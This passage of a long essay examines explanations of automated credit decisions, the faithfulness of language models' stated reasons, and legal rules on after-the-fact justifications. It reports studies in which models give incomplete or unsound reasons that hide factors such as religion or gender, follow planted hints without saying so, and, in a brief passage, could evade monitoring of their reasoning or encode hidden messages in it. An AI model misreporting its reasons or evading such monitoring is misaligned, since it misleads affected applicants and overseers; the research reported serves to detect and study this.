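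An example adapted from theirs shows how this happens. Let a single input x, between 0 and 1, equal the true chance of repayment, and let the cut-off for approval be 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the lender refuses her. Someone at 0.26 gets 0.52, so the lender approves him. She can point to him as a near-identical person who got the loan, but his true chance of repayment is only 0.26, so the lender should have refused him too.

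The German case is extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues searched all the refused applicants for the smallest such change, and used a decision tree grown without limit. The tree classified 68 per cent of applicants correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for about 70 per cent.

LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one person, supports an even weaker conclusion. The rule of thumb here is that some features should always help, or always hurt. In the small example, an applicant at 0.6 would learn from LIME that a higher x lowers her score, when it should raise it. The model's estimates near her are wrong, but every decision within 0.1 of her is correct, because the estimates and the true chances there are all above 0.5.

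Anchors is a method that finds conditions under which the decision hardly ever changes for similar people. In the German data, a simple tree would refuse all 83 training applicants who had a certain current-account status and wanted a loan for more than 31 months, so those two conditions form an anchor. Someone might object that good savings are sufficient reason to approve a long loan, and ten applicants met both the anchor's conditions and those of this savings rule. If the objection is right, the tree is wrong about those ten. An applicant among them has grounds for reversal, but those grounds come from the savings rule, which she could have cited without the anchor. For anyone else, the anchor shows only that the lender would misjudge other people.

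Under Huang and Grote's lower standard, a nearby error might be enough to start a review. But as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, most models make errors somewhere, so a lender could reply that the same complaint would reopen almost any refusal.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues think that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that decide the same case differently. As an illustration, suppose a lender repeats its training 100 times and varies only arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. The models are about equally good overall, but 60 would refuse a certain applicant and 40 would approve her. If refusal is the epistemically correct decision, 40 of the models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 60 are. So a model picked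 at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing)

This assumes that the lender's data about her are correct and that it has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. The estimate also tends to be too low when the lender trains few models. With only two, it would average 24 per cent in this example, because the two models would often agree by chance.

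The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It can never exceed 50 per cent, so it can't show that a mistake was more likely than not. It also measures the risk of picking one of these models at random, rather than the chance that the lender's actual refusal was wrong. If 60 models would approve her and 40 would refuse her, the bound is still 40 per cent, although she would have a stronger complaint if refused. If all the models agree, the bound is zero, even if they all make the same mistake. Disagreement on this scale does show that the lender had little basis for choosing refusal over approval. That is a strong reason for someone to review the case, but reversing the decision would also require a rule that gives the applicant the benefit of the doubt.

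An applicant has a stronger argument if the model used wrong input values. If she can prove the correct values, and the model would approve her with them, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. The four-factor applicant could get her refusal reversed by proving that her recorded utilisation was wrong, but proving only that the recorded delinquency was wrong would not be enough.

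The third kind is evidence about something that was not in the model's input, if that evidence is strong enough to change the decision. If software flags a student for cheating, for example, she could produce drafts or a version history to show that she wrote the essay. Yaojun's diagnosis is also evidence of this kind if the model had no information about it. The principle is that people should base a judgement on all the evidence they have.

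Freiesleben and colleagues support this principle with a theorem that, with the best possible predictions, extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, but this is guaranteed only for a cut-off of 50 per cent. Suppose a lender requires a 75 per cent chance of repayment and all its applicants appear to have an 80 per cent chance. It approves everyone and makes the wrong decision for 20 per cent of them. New evidence then divides them into two equal groups, with chances of 70 and 90 per cent. The lender now refuses the first group, most of whom would have repaid, and makes the wrong decision for 40 per cent of all applicants. It still gains from the new evidence if a default costs it three times as much as losing a good customer, which is what a 75 per cent cut-off implies. The case for considering extra evidence therefore holds if one weighs mistakes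 by their cost to the lender instead of counting them equally.

In practice, a lender rarely has a model that can process whatever evidence an applicant sends in. The applicant has to persuade someone that the evidence changes the odds enough, and the outcome may depend on negotiation.

### Whether varying the data helps people challenge a decision

In its Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union said explanations should help the affected person contest the decision. It suggested that a firm could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

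The best argument for this suggestion is that it helps people find errors in their files. The Court pointed out that people have a separate right to see their data and check that they are correct, but a firm may hold thousands of items, and variations show a person which ones to check first. If she finds a wrong entry that would have changed the result, she has the strongest kind of evidence for a reversal, without having to understand a formula. The Court's wording also allows for more than one counterfactual. One way to apply it is the Bayreuth court's order to disclose what the score would have been without each item of data. Such a list would have shown the four-factor applicant that her utilisation and her credit history each made the difference.

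Langenbucher and Bauer object that the firm chooses the variations. It could tell the applicant in the four-factor example only about the delinquency and the inquiries. Variations also test only the model the firm used, so they can't show that equally good models would have approved her, or that evidence outside the file should change the decision. They can reveal discrimination only if the firm varies the protected characteristic or a proxy for it, and the firm has little reason to volunteer that. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already entitle people to information about disagreement between models. That seems optimistic, because the Court requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", which doesn't cover models the firm never used.

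She may also be unable to tell whether the variations are true. The Viennese court had asked whether an explanation must allow the person to verify it, and warned that firms could otherwise give incorrect information. It had reason to worry, because Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman whom the mobile operator refused that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, in a score that made her look creditworthy. The Court of Justice answered that the firm must explain the profile that actually led to the refusal, but didn't require it to give her enough information to test the explanation herself.

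The suggestion therefore serves the Court's aim fairly well for one kind of challenge, a dispute about wrong data, if the firm also shows her the data and reports every entry or small group of entries that would have changed the result. National courts could insist on this, because the Court said only that variations could be sufficient, and it separately required that the person be able to understand which of her data the firm used. One variation chosen by the firm would not be enough, because she couldn't tell whether another entry, possibly the wrong one, would also have changed the result.

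## Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

To explain a conventional credit model's decision, a firm has to calculate separately which entries in the application mattered. If a language model makes the decision, the firm can prompt it for reasons, and it will generate a fluent paragraph about the application. Nothing in this process checks how the model reached its answer.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. This process produces both the decision, such as "reject", and the reason given for it, such as "because her debts are too high for her income".

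Some models answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. That reasoning can affect the answer, because the model calculates the answer from text that includes it. But the text also includes the whole application, so the applicant's name or religion can affect both the answer directly and which reasons the model writes.

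*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models may write coherent but misleading reasons because they tend to please the user, invent things or carry biases. It also points out that the same model can give different answers and reasons for the same input. This makes self-explanations hard to test, because if the answer changes after a tester alters one fact, the change may be due to chance.

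A lender can also have a language model explain a refusal decided by another system, rather than a decision of its own. A tester can compare this explanation with the other system's actual rules or scores, but it can still mislead. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, found that a person can be given a correct reason, fix what it names, and be refused again. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that smaller models' explanations can be less accurate for some social groups than for others.

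### Incomplete and unsound reasons

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a self-explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it omits a fact that affected the answer, and unsound if it cites a fact that didn't. The CFPB's comments on credit notices forbid both.

Their example of an incomplete explanation comes from an earlier study by Matton and colleagues. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had to choose the better-qualified nurse from two short descriptions. It preferred candidate B, a woman of 26, in 74 per cent of 100 trials. The experimenters then swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the same. After the swap, the model preferred candidate A, now a woman of 54, in 70 per cent of trials. None of its explanations in either version gave gender as a reason. In one explanation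 the model praised B's problem-solving skills, and in another, after the swap, it praised A's age and experience.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, looked for unsound reasons. The "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, such as films, each with a short profile. Small language models picked one answer and gave reasons for rejecting another, based on what its profile supposedly lacked. About 32 per cent of the specific reasons were false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing detail.

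When the rejected candidate's profile really did lack what the model said was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the model again. In one group of models, this shifted the choice towards the rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. A second group showed no clear effect. An irrelevant sentence also shifted the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when he added it to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. So the stated reason sometimes affected the choice, but some of the shift was unrelated to that reason.

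Much of this research goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). As Luo and colleagues summarise it, social stereotypes sometimes influenced the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Turpin and colleagues also put hints about the answer into questions. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them.

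### How one sentence about religion changes a loan decision

A planted hint is artificial, and a tester has to know in advance what to plant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for "unverbalised biases", factors that shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites. In the paper, "bias" means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

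Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, made three kinds of decision. As recruiters, they decided whether to interview people, using 1,336 pairs of a résumé and a job description. As loan officers, they handled 2,500 invented applications, and as admissions officers, 1,500.

For each task, another language model read 30 of the applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggested traits that might matter. For each trait, the researchers generated two versions of an application meant to differ only in that trait. A quality check removed 42 per cent of the suggested traits, for instance because the two versions also differed in other ways. The model under test then decided on each version and wrote out its reasoning.

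Only the pairs with different decisions are evidence of an effect. Let D⁺ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the trait, and D⁻ the number in which it accepts only the other version. If the trait has no effect, chance should produce about as many of one as of the other. McNemar's test measures how surprising the imbalance is. In its usual form, it calculates:

z = (D⁺ − D⁻) / √(D⁺ + D⁻)

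The further z is from zero, the less likely it is that chance produced the imbalance. With many traits to test, a few would look significant by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual 5 per cent significance level by the number of traits.

To count as unverbalised, a trait also had to be cited as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs with different decisions. Dismissing the trait as "not a factor" counted as citing it, but merely repeating the fact from the application did not.

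Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one version and approved the other. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it wrote that the applicant's general creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion either time. Over 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs that received different decisions.

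A rejected applicant would have no reason to doubt this explanation. Her debt ratio is in her file, and a lender may lawfully consider it. It may also have been part of the cause, since the model might have approved both versions of the application if the ratio had been lower. The explanation is therefore incomplete, but not necessarily wrong.

No one can be sure that religion caused that particular rejection, either. A difference of 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications is a net difference of about 92 approvals. Working backwards through the formula from the published significance level gives roughly 350 pairs with different decisions. About 220 of these favoured the minority religion and 130 went the other way. Some of these decisions probably changed by chance. The imbalance shows that religion affected the model's decisions overall, but it doesn't identify the applicants whose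 result depended on it.

### Small effects, mostly in one direction

The unverbalised gender effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found all favoured women, and the unverbalised race or ethnicity effects all favoured the minority group. The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Some unverbalised effects did not involve demographic groups. For example, three models favoured loan applicants whose English seemed better, and two favoured applications with a formal tone.

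Models often did cite the trait being tested. The published results cover 182 combinations of a model and a trait, although several of the traits are different ways of testing gender or race. In 51 of these, the trait was an unverbalised bias. In another 40, the model cited the trait too often for it to count as one. In the remaining 91, the trait had no significant effect or the researchers hadn't tested it on that model. In the loan task, religion was an unverbalised bias only for Claude Sonnet 4, because the other six models all cited it too often.

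A model that mentions a trait may still misstate the trait's role in its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models did. In loan decisions, it called them, for example, "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the trait did affect the decision, that remark was false. The method still counts it as citing the trait, so Grok has a short list of unverbalised biases.

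Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by giving a model secret instructions to favour certain traits and conceal that it was doing so. The method detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly set aside all 40 biases that the model stated openly. The individual effects are less certain than the general pattern, because about a third of them have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero. The direction of the effects may also partly reflect other differences between the versions. For example, a woman's name might suit some of the occupations on the résumés better than a man's.

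### Evidence that the reasons are informative

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether reading a model's reasons helps someone predict what the model will do next. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models made yes-or-no judgements about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave.

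Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, then predicted how that model would answer a similar question, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The similar questions mostly came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. There were 7,000 pairs of questions.

The measure is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

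NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors are right 75 per cent of the time without explanations and 82 per cent with them. They have gained 7 percentage points out of a possible 25, so the NSG is 28 per cent. The NSG would be negative if the explanations made the predictors less accurate.

All 18 models scored between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (a series of related models) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, which suggests that they contain some information that models from other families lack.

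However, explanations from other models, which amount to sensible guesses, provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations. For Google's Gemma 3 family, the gains were 35.0 and 33.2 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest model and between 6 and 9 per cent for the larger ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and wrote that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it went against that principle and chose to swerve into the men.

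This example involves gender, but protected traits were not generally behind the failures. For each feature, Mayne and colleagues calculated how much more often explanations were highly misleading when that feature changed between the two questions:

Relative risk = P(misleading | feature changed) / P(misleading | feature unchanged)

When models predicted people's incomes, education and occupation clearly raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while sex, race and age left it about the same. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task, and that there is little sign that they hide social bias.

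### How both findings can be true

Mayne and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps on average over many changes to the input, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues look for particular facts that explanations leave out. An explanation that helps on average can still leave out such a fact.

In the loan task, suppose a predictor reads Claude Sonnet 4's reasons, which rarely cite religion, and assumes that religion makes no difference. If about 350 of the 2,500 pairs got different decisions, the predictor will be right about 86 per cent of the time. Leaving out religion therefore makes the explanation only slightly less useful for predicting the model's behaviour, although religion's effect may be what a refused applicant most needs to know.

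For the same reason, the finding on protected traits does little to rule out effects as small as the ones Arcuschin and colleagues found. A trait that shifts a few decisions in a hundred causes few wrong predictions, and the relative risk counts only the cases in which all five predictors were wrong. The finding is still good evidence that these models don't conceal a large effect of sex or race in the income task.

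Good average results also don't show that any particular explanation is faithful. Even for the best models, most of the predictors' mistakes remained after they read the reasons, and a refused applicant can't tell whether the explanation she received is misleading. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The tasks also differed, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models.

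A lender that wants to send a model's explanation of its own decision as the statement of reasons would therefore have to check the explanation for that particular decision. It could change the cited facts one at a time, then the uncited ones, and run the model repeatedly on each version to separate real effects from chance. The lender would then have a list of the facts that mattered, and could write the statement from that list instead of using the model's explanation.

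### Whether a plausible reason counts as an explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a position paper from May, argues that researchers are too quick to treat plausible reasons as explanations. The argument has four premises:

1. Predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it are three different achievements, and each needs its own evidence.
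2. A system can manage the first two without the third. It could predict choices from correlations and then attach a reason that sounds right.
3. The usual evidence would look the same for such a system. Accurate predictions don't show what produced the choices, and a reason can be convincing without being true. Even written reasoning that improves the predictions may only help to organise them.
4. A system deserves credit for the strongest claim that its evidence supports, and no more.

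Wang concludes that language models don't yet deserve credit for explaining decisions. A researcher would first have to specify what the explanation is supposed to track, and show that the model does better than a system that only tells plausible stories. For example, if a model says that someone chose between gambles as she did because she dislikes losses, the researcher could test this by describing the same gambles as gains and checking whether her choices change as the explanation implies.

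Wang writes about models' accounts of human decisions, so applying the argument to a model's account of its own decision is an extension. The first, second and fourth premises carry over easily. The third needs to be reconsidered, because researchers can rerun a model with altered inputs as often as they like, which they can't do with a person. Mayne and colleagues made roughly the comparison that Wang asks for. They compared a model's self-explanations with those of an outside model that can write a plausible explanation and knows the answer, but not how the first model reached it. The self-explanations were more predictive, so they deserve some credit, but the narrow margin suggests that an outside model could supply most of their predictive value.

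Wang discusses the objection that a reason is an explanation if it helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision. Wang accepts helpfulness as a standard for communicating with users, but not as evidence of why a decision happened. For a refused applicant, helpfulness is mostly not enough under the law either, because both the American notice and the EU's explanation must describe how the decision was actually made.

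Another objection is that people's accounts of their own choices are unreliable too, which also matters for any comparison between models and judges. Wang replies that psychologists don't take those accounts at face value either. They treat the accounts as data whose value depends on the method used to collect them.

### Reasoning that the model needs for its answer

A more specific defence of self-explanations is that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning should be informative because it has to contain the steps that lead to the answer. Du and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues and the evaluation group METR with finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

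Their own experiments give the reply some support. They measured the importance of each step in a model's reasoning:

Importance = P(same final answer, starting after the step) − P(same final answer, starting before the step)

To estimate these probabilities, they restarted the model 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer. Nearly every response to the hardest competition mathematics problems contained at least one step that clearly mattered, while fewer responses to easier problems did. The models were small, and most of the analysis used mathematics problems.

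The model's written reasoning didn't reliably show which steps mattered to its answer. In one geometry problem, the model checked twice for an error. The first check changed nothing, while the second raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models were poor at identifying the important steps from reading the text.

The reply is also weaker for lending than for mathematics. A model can probably decide whether to approve a loan from a short list of figures without writing anything out, so the written reasoning may not be necessary. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even necessary reasoning doesn't have to include everything that affects the answer. The model might need to write out the debt ratio calculation and still be more lenient about the ratio for one applicant than for another.

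### Newer models and what their developers report

Both main studies used models from 2025. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 more recent or larger models that anyone can download, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They gave each model information about a person's preferences, such as political views, and a task in which those preferences might affect the answer. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

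They varied how the information arrived. It came either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, such as an email search, and either as a direct summary or as raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

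The experiment involved users' preferences rather than applicants' traits, so its figures don't apply directly to lending. But a lender's system might well fetch bank statements and letters from a database, and a model could infer an applicant's religion from them without anyone stating it. The reasoning in this experiment revealed least under those conditions.

Developers also measure faithfulness, mainly because they read models' reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They list three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may have reached its answer before writing the reasoning, it may use the text to do calculations that the text doesn't show, or the wording may contain a hidden code. Each needs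 its own tests, and none of the three companies reports a full set.

Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking, which persists in its models but is becoming less common in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically cover faithfulness in its safety reports, although its researchers have published on the subject.

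OpenAI also says that Astra-class models could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, whereas a model making an ordinary loan decision has no instruction to hide anything. A lender couldn't use any of these results to estimate how often a model's reasons for refusing credit would be wrong.

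### Changing the answer to fit the reasons

Telling models to be more open has had mixed results. Gema and colleagues asked their models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. In seven of the 15 models, this narrowed the gap between how open they were about information in the user's message and how open they were about information from a tool. In four others, it widened the gap. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in the user's message.

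Luo and colleagues tried a different approach, which leaves the explanation alone and changes the decision to match it:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second model lists the facts in the question and marks those that the explanation credits.
3. The second model removes all the other facts.
4. The first model answers the shortened question without seeing the original, and this new answer and explanation replace the old ones.

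In the nurse example, the explanation doesn't cite gender as a reason, so the second model removes gender, which then can't affect the new answer. This works if the second model makes no mistakes and the new explanation cites the same facts as the old one. The lender doesn't need access to the model's internal workings, and nobody has to guess in advance which facts might secretly influence the decision.

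To test the method, Luo and colleagues compared how strongly each fact affected the answer with how often the explanations credited it. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match. On questions with a planted hint, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, it rose for three models, from 0.78 to 0.79, from 0.73 to 0.80 and from 0.62 to 0.82, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The method seems to work well when the hidden influence is one sentence that the second model can easily cut out, but a trait that shows in someone's name, job history and way of writing is harder to remove.

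Two older methods also work without retraining the model. One splits a question into parts that the model answers separately, and the other has the model write its reasoning as a program that then produces the answer. Luo and colleagues object that a hidden fact can still influence which parts or which program the model chooses. Still, combining question splitting with removal gave the best correlations for two of the three models on the stereotype questions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) instead retrains the model, rewarding it for mentioning an added fact if and only if that fact changed its decision.

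A lender that used the removal method would have to act on the second answer, since the explanation doesn't describe the first. This helps if the removed fact was the applicant's religion. But if the explanation merely left out her steady income, the method removes that too, and she may lose a loan that she should have got. The method also doesn't correct unsound reasons, because a fact that the explanation cites as a reason stays in the application whether or not it made any difference. The lender could therefore still tell her in its letter to fix something that played no part in the refusal.

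## Whether a reason composed after the decision can justify it

A lender whose letter named the wrong reason might still argue that the refusal was right. In the earlier example of a rationalisation, high card balances caused the refusal, but the lender's letter cited a recent serious delinquency, which its policy treats as disqualifying. The American notice rules forbid that letter but don't settle whether the delinquency can justify the refusal itself. There are serious legal arguments on both sides.

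### The case for ignoring how a decision came about

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which is how someone came to an idea, from the context of justification, which is the evidence and argument for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists accepted the structure because it fitted their experiments.

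Górski applies this distinction to law, drawing on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who contrasts technical explanations with legal justifications. A judge's intuitions and prejudices may affect a ruling, but the judge defends it with legal sources. On this view, a tenant can't overturn an eviction order just because the judge was irritable that morning. An appeal court asks whether the facts and the law support the order, though the tenant can separately challenge it if the judge was biased.

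The strongest defence of after-the-fact reasons is that if the purpose of a reason is to show that the rules allowed or required a decision, it can do so even if it is written after the decision. Suppose an official misreads a form and refuses a benefit, but the claimant's income is above the legal limit anyway. Reversing the refusal because of the official's mistake would only lead to a second refusal.

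Górski also thinks that technical explanations often amount to a "regulatory fiction", in which a firm formally complies with transparency rules but the consumer learns nothing useful. He and his colleagues showed lawyers texts in which software had marked the passages that most influenced a model, and the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally work with. Górski compares a bank that relies on a credit score to a judge who relies on an expert. A Polish judge may follow the expert's opinion, but can't justify the judgment just by reporting that the expert decided the matter.

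He is right that a list of weights is not an argument. But his alternative, "justifiable AI", could produce a regulatory fiction of its own. He suggests that a language model could write the justification from the applicant's file and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to support it. He acknowledges that language models can invent facts, but even if every fact were correct, the argument might have nothing to do with why the bank refused the applicant.

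Górski's standard offers some protection against this. He relies on guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators. Under these guidelines, the firm should say which categories of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the profile and how it used that profile in the decision about this person. Most of these are facts about how the firm made the decision, so it can't supply them by composing a good argument afterwards.

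### Courts that ask for the actual ground

American courts don't let a government agency defend an order with a reason it thought of later. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, a financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan that let other investors exchange their preferred shares for shares in the new company, but required the managers to give theirs up for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest.

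The Commission said it was merely applying principles that courts had established for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission then argued that its own experience with reorganisations justified a stricter rule. This might have been a good reason, but the Commission hadn't based its order on it, so the Court would not uphold the order on that ground.

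The same judgment preserves the opposite rule for lower courts. An appeal court upholds a correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, because sending the case back for the same answer would be wasteful. The Court treated the Commission differently because the Commission's order depended on a policy judgement that only it had authority to make. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds Acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated. American law therefore often accepts substitute reasons, though not from agencies.

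After the managers won, the Commission reconsidered and reached the same result for a new reason, and the US Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. As the body responsible for the decision, the Commission could use the new reason to support a new decision, but that reason could not justify the old one.

The *Chenery* rule concerns the reasons an agency gives when it acts, but those reasons may not be sincere. The US Supreme Court addressed that problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said that the Department of Justice wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. A majority of the Court held that his decision was reasonable and reasonably explained.

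The records showed, however, that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking of voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department to request it. The civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the only reason Ross had given seemed contrived, and it sent the decision back.

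In this case, the Court rejected a reason that would otherwise have been adequate, which is strong evidence against the view that any sufficient reason can justify a decision. But the ruling is narrow. The Court did not hold that the decision itself was invalid, and it confirmed that officials may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting on this point, wrote that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He warned that opponents of almost any policy could accuse officials of insincerity.

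These rules would give only limited protection to someone denied a benefit because of a model's score. If software composes a lawful-sounding reason and the agency sends it with the denial, *Chenery* probably doesn't exclude it, because the agency gave the reason when it made the decision. The claimant could argue that the reason was contrived, but courts normally look behind the official record only after a strong showing of bad faith. An agency that believed the reason its software composed may not have acted in bad faith.

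### English law and hidden reasons

English judges are suspicious of late reasons but sometimes accept them. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes a kind of bargain in which courts reviewing a public authority's decision generally accept its version of the facts, because they rarely hear witnesses. In return, they hold the authority to the reasons it recorded at the time, since a later account may be only what it wishes it had said. The Court of Appeal said in *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995) that when the reasons in a decision letter are clearly flawed, reasons first offered during the lawsuit should save the decision only in very exceptional cases.

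One exception shows that judges consider who supplied the later reasons and when. A student complained that Chelsea College of Art and Design had not taken proper account of her difficulties when it graded her work. A college committee rejected her complaint without answering her main objections. According to a later judgment on BAILII, a public archive of British court decisions, the head of the college, who had not taken part in the decision, supplied the missing reasons about three months later, when he knew she was going to court.

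In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design*, the judge considered whether the reasons the head of the college later gave were the real reasons of the whole committee or a justification made up in retrospect. He also considered the delay and whether the new reasons were consistent with the old ones. New Law Journal reports that he accepted them, but "not without considerable hesitation". A language model that explains another system's refusal is in much the same position as the head of the college, because it gives reasons for a decision it didn't make.

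As in *Chenery*, an authority can usually correct its reasons by deciding again. The blog describes a case in which a parish showed that a council had given bad reasons for allowing a development. The parish still lost, partly because the council had by then made the same decision again with proper reasons.

In discrimination law, the existence of a lawful reason for a decision may not be enough to justify it. If an American worker proves that her employer's stated reason is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one, a court may infer that the employer discriminated. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a woman claimed that her employer had dismissed her because of her age. The employer later discovered that she had copied confidential documents, and said it would have dismissed her for that. The US Supreme Court held that this could reduce her award but could not excuse the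 dismissal, because the employer hadn't known about the copying when it dismissed her.

A hidden reason can count even if the person who gives the official reason believes it. In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that if a superior wants to dismiss an employee for one reason but hides it behind an invented one, which the manager appointed to decide then adopts, the hidden reason is the reason for the dismissal.

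A loan officer who approves a model's refusal and honestly repeats the software's reason is in a similar position. But the ruling is about a person who concealed a motive, so a court would have to extend it to cover an explanation that misleads without anyone intending it to.

### Which decisions need the real reason

The cases suggest that the answer depends mainly on how much choice the decision-maker had and whether the law forbids certain grounds.

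| Situation | Example | What kind of reason can justify the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A rule dictates the result | A claimant's income is above a benefit's fixed limit | A sufficient reason, whenever someone finds it |
| The decision-maker has a choice | An agency decides how strictly to treat company managers | The real reason, or a new decision based on the new reason |
| The law forbids some grounds | Religion may have influenced a loan refusal | The real reason, even if a lawful one was also available |

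In the second situation, a sufficient reason shows only that the decision-maker was allowed to refuse, not that they would have refused on that ground after considering it.

Private lenders mostly have this kind of choice. *Chenery* doesn't bind them, so applying its reasoning to them is an analogy. If the lender in the opening example refuses everyone with a recent serious delinquency, it would have refused the applicant anyway, and the delinquency justifies the result. If it has approved others with the same record, the delinquency only made refusal possible, and the lender should reconsider her application and decide whether it would refuse her on that ground. If her religion contributed to the refusal, the delinquency doesn't make the refusal lawful.

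This concerns only whether the refusal is justified. An applicant who wants to correct her file or improve her chances always needs the real reason, and statutes may entitle her to it.

### People rationalise too

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that if we accept reasons from judges and officials who may not know what influenced their decisions, we should not demand much more from machines.

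People may know little about why they made a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that they had asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The passers-by preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

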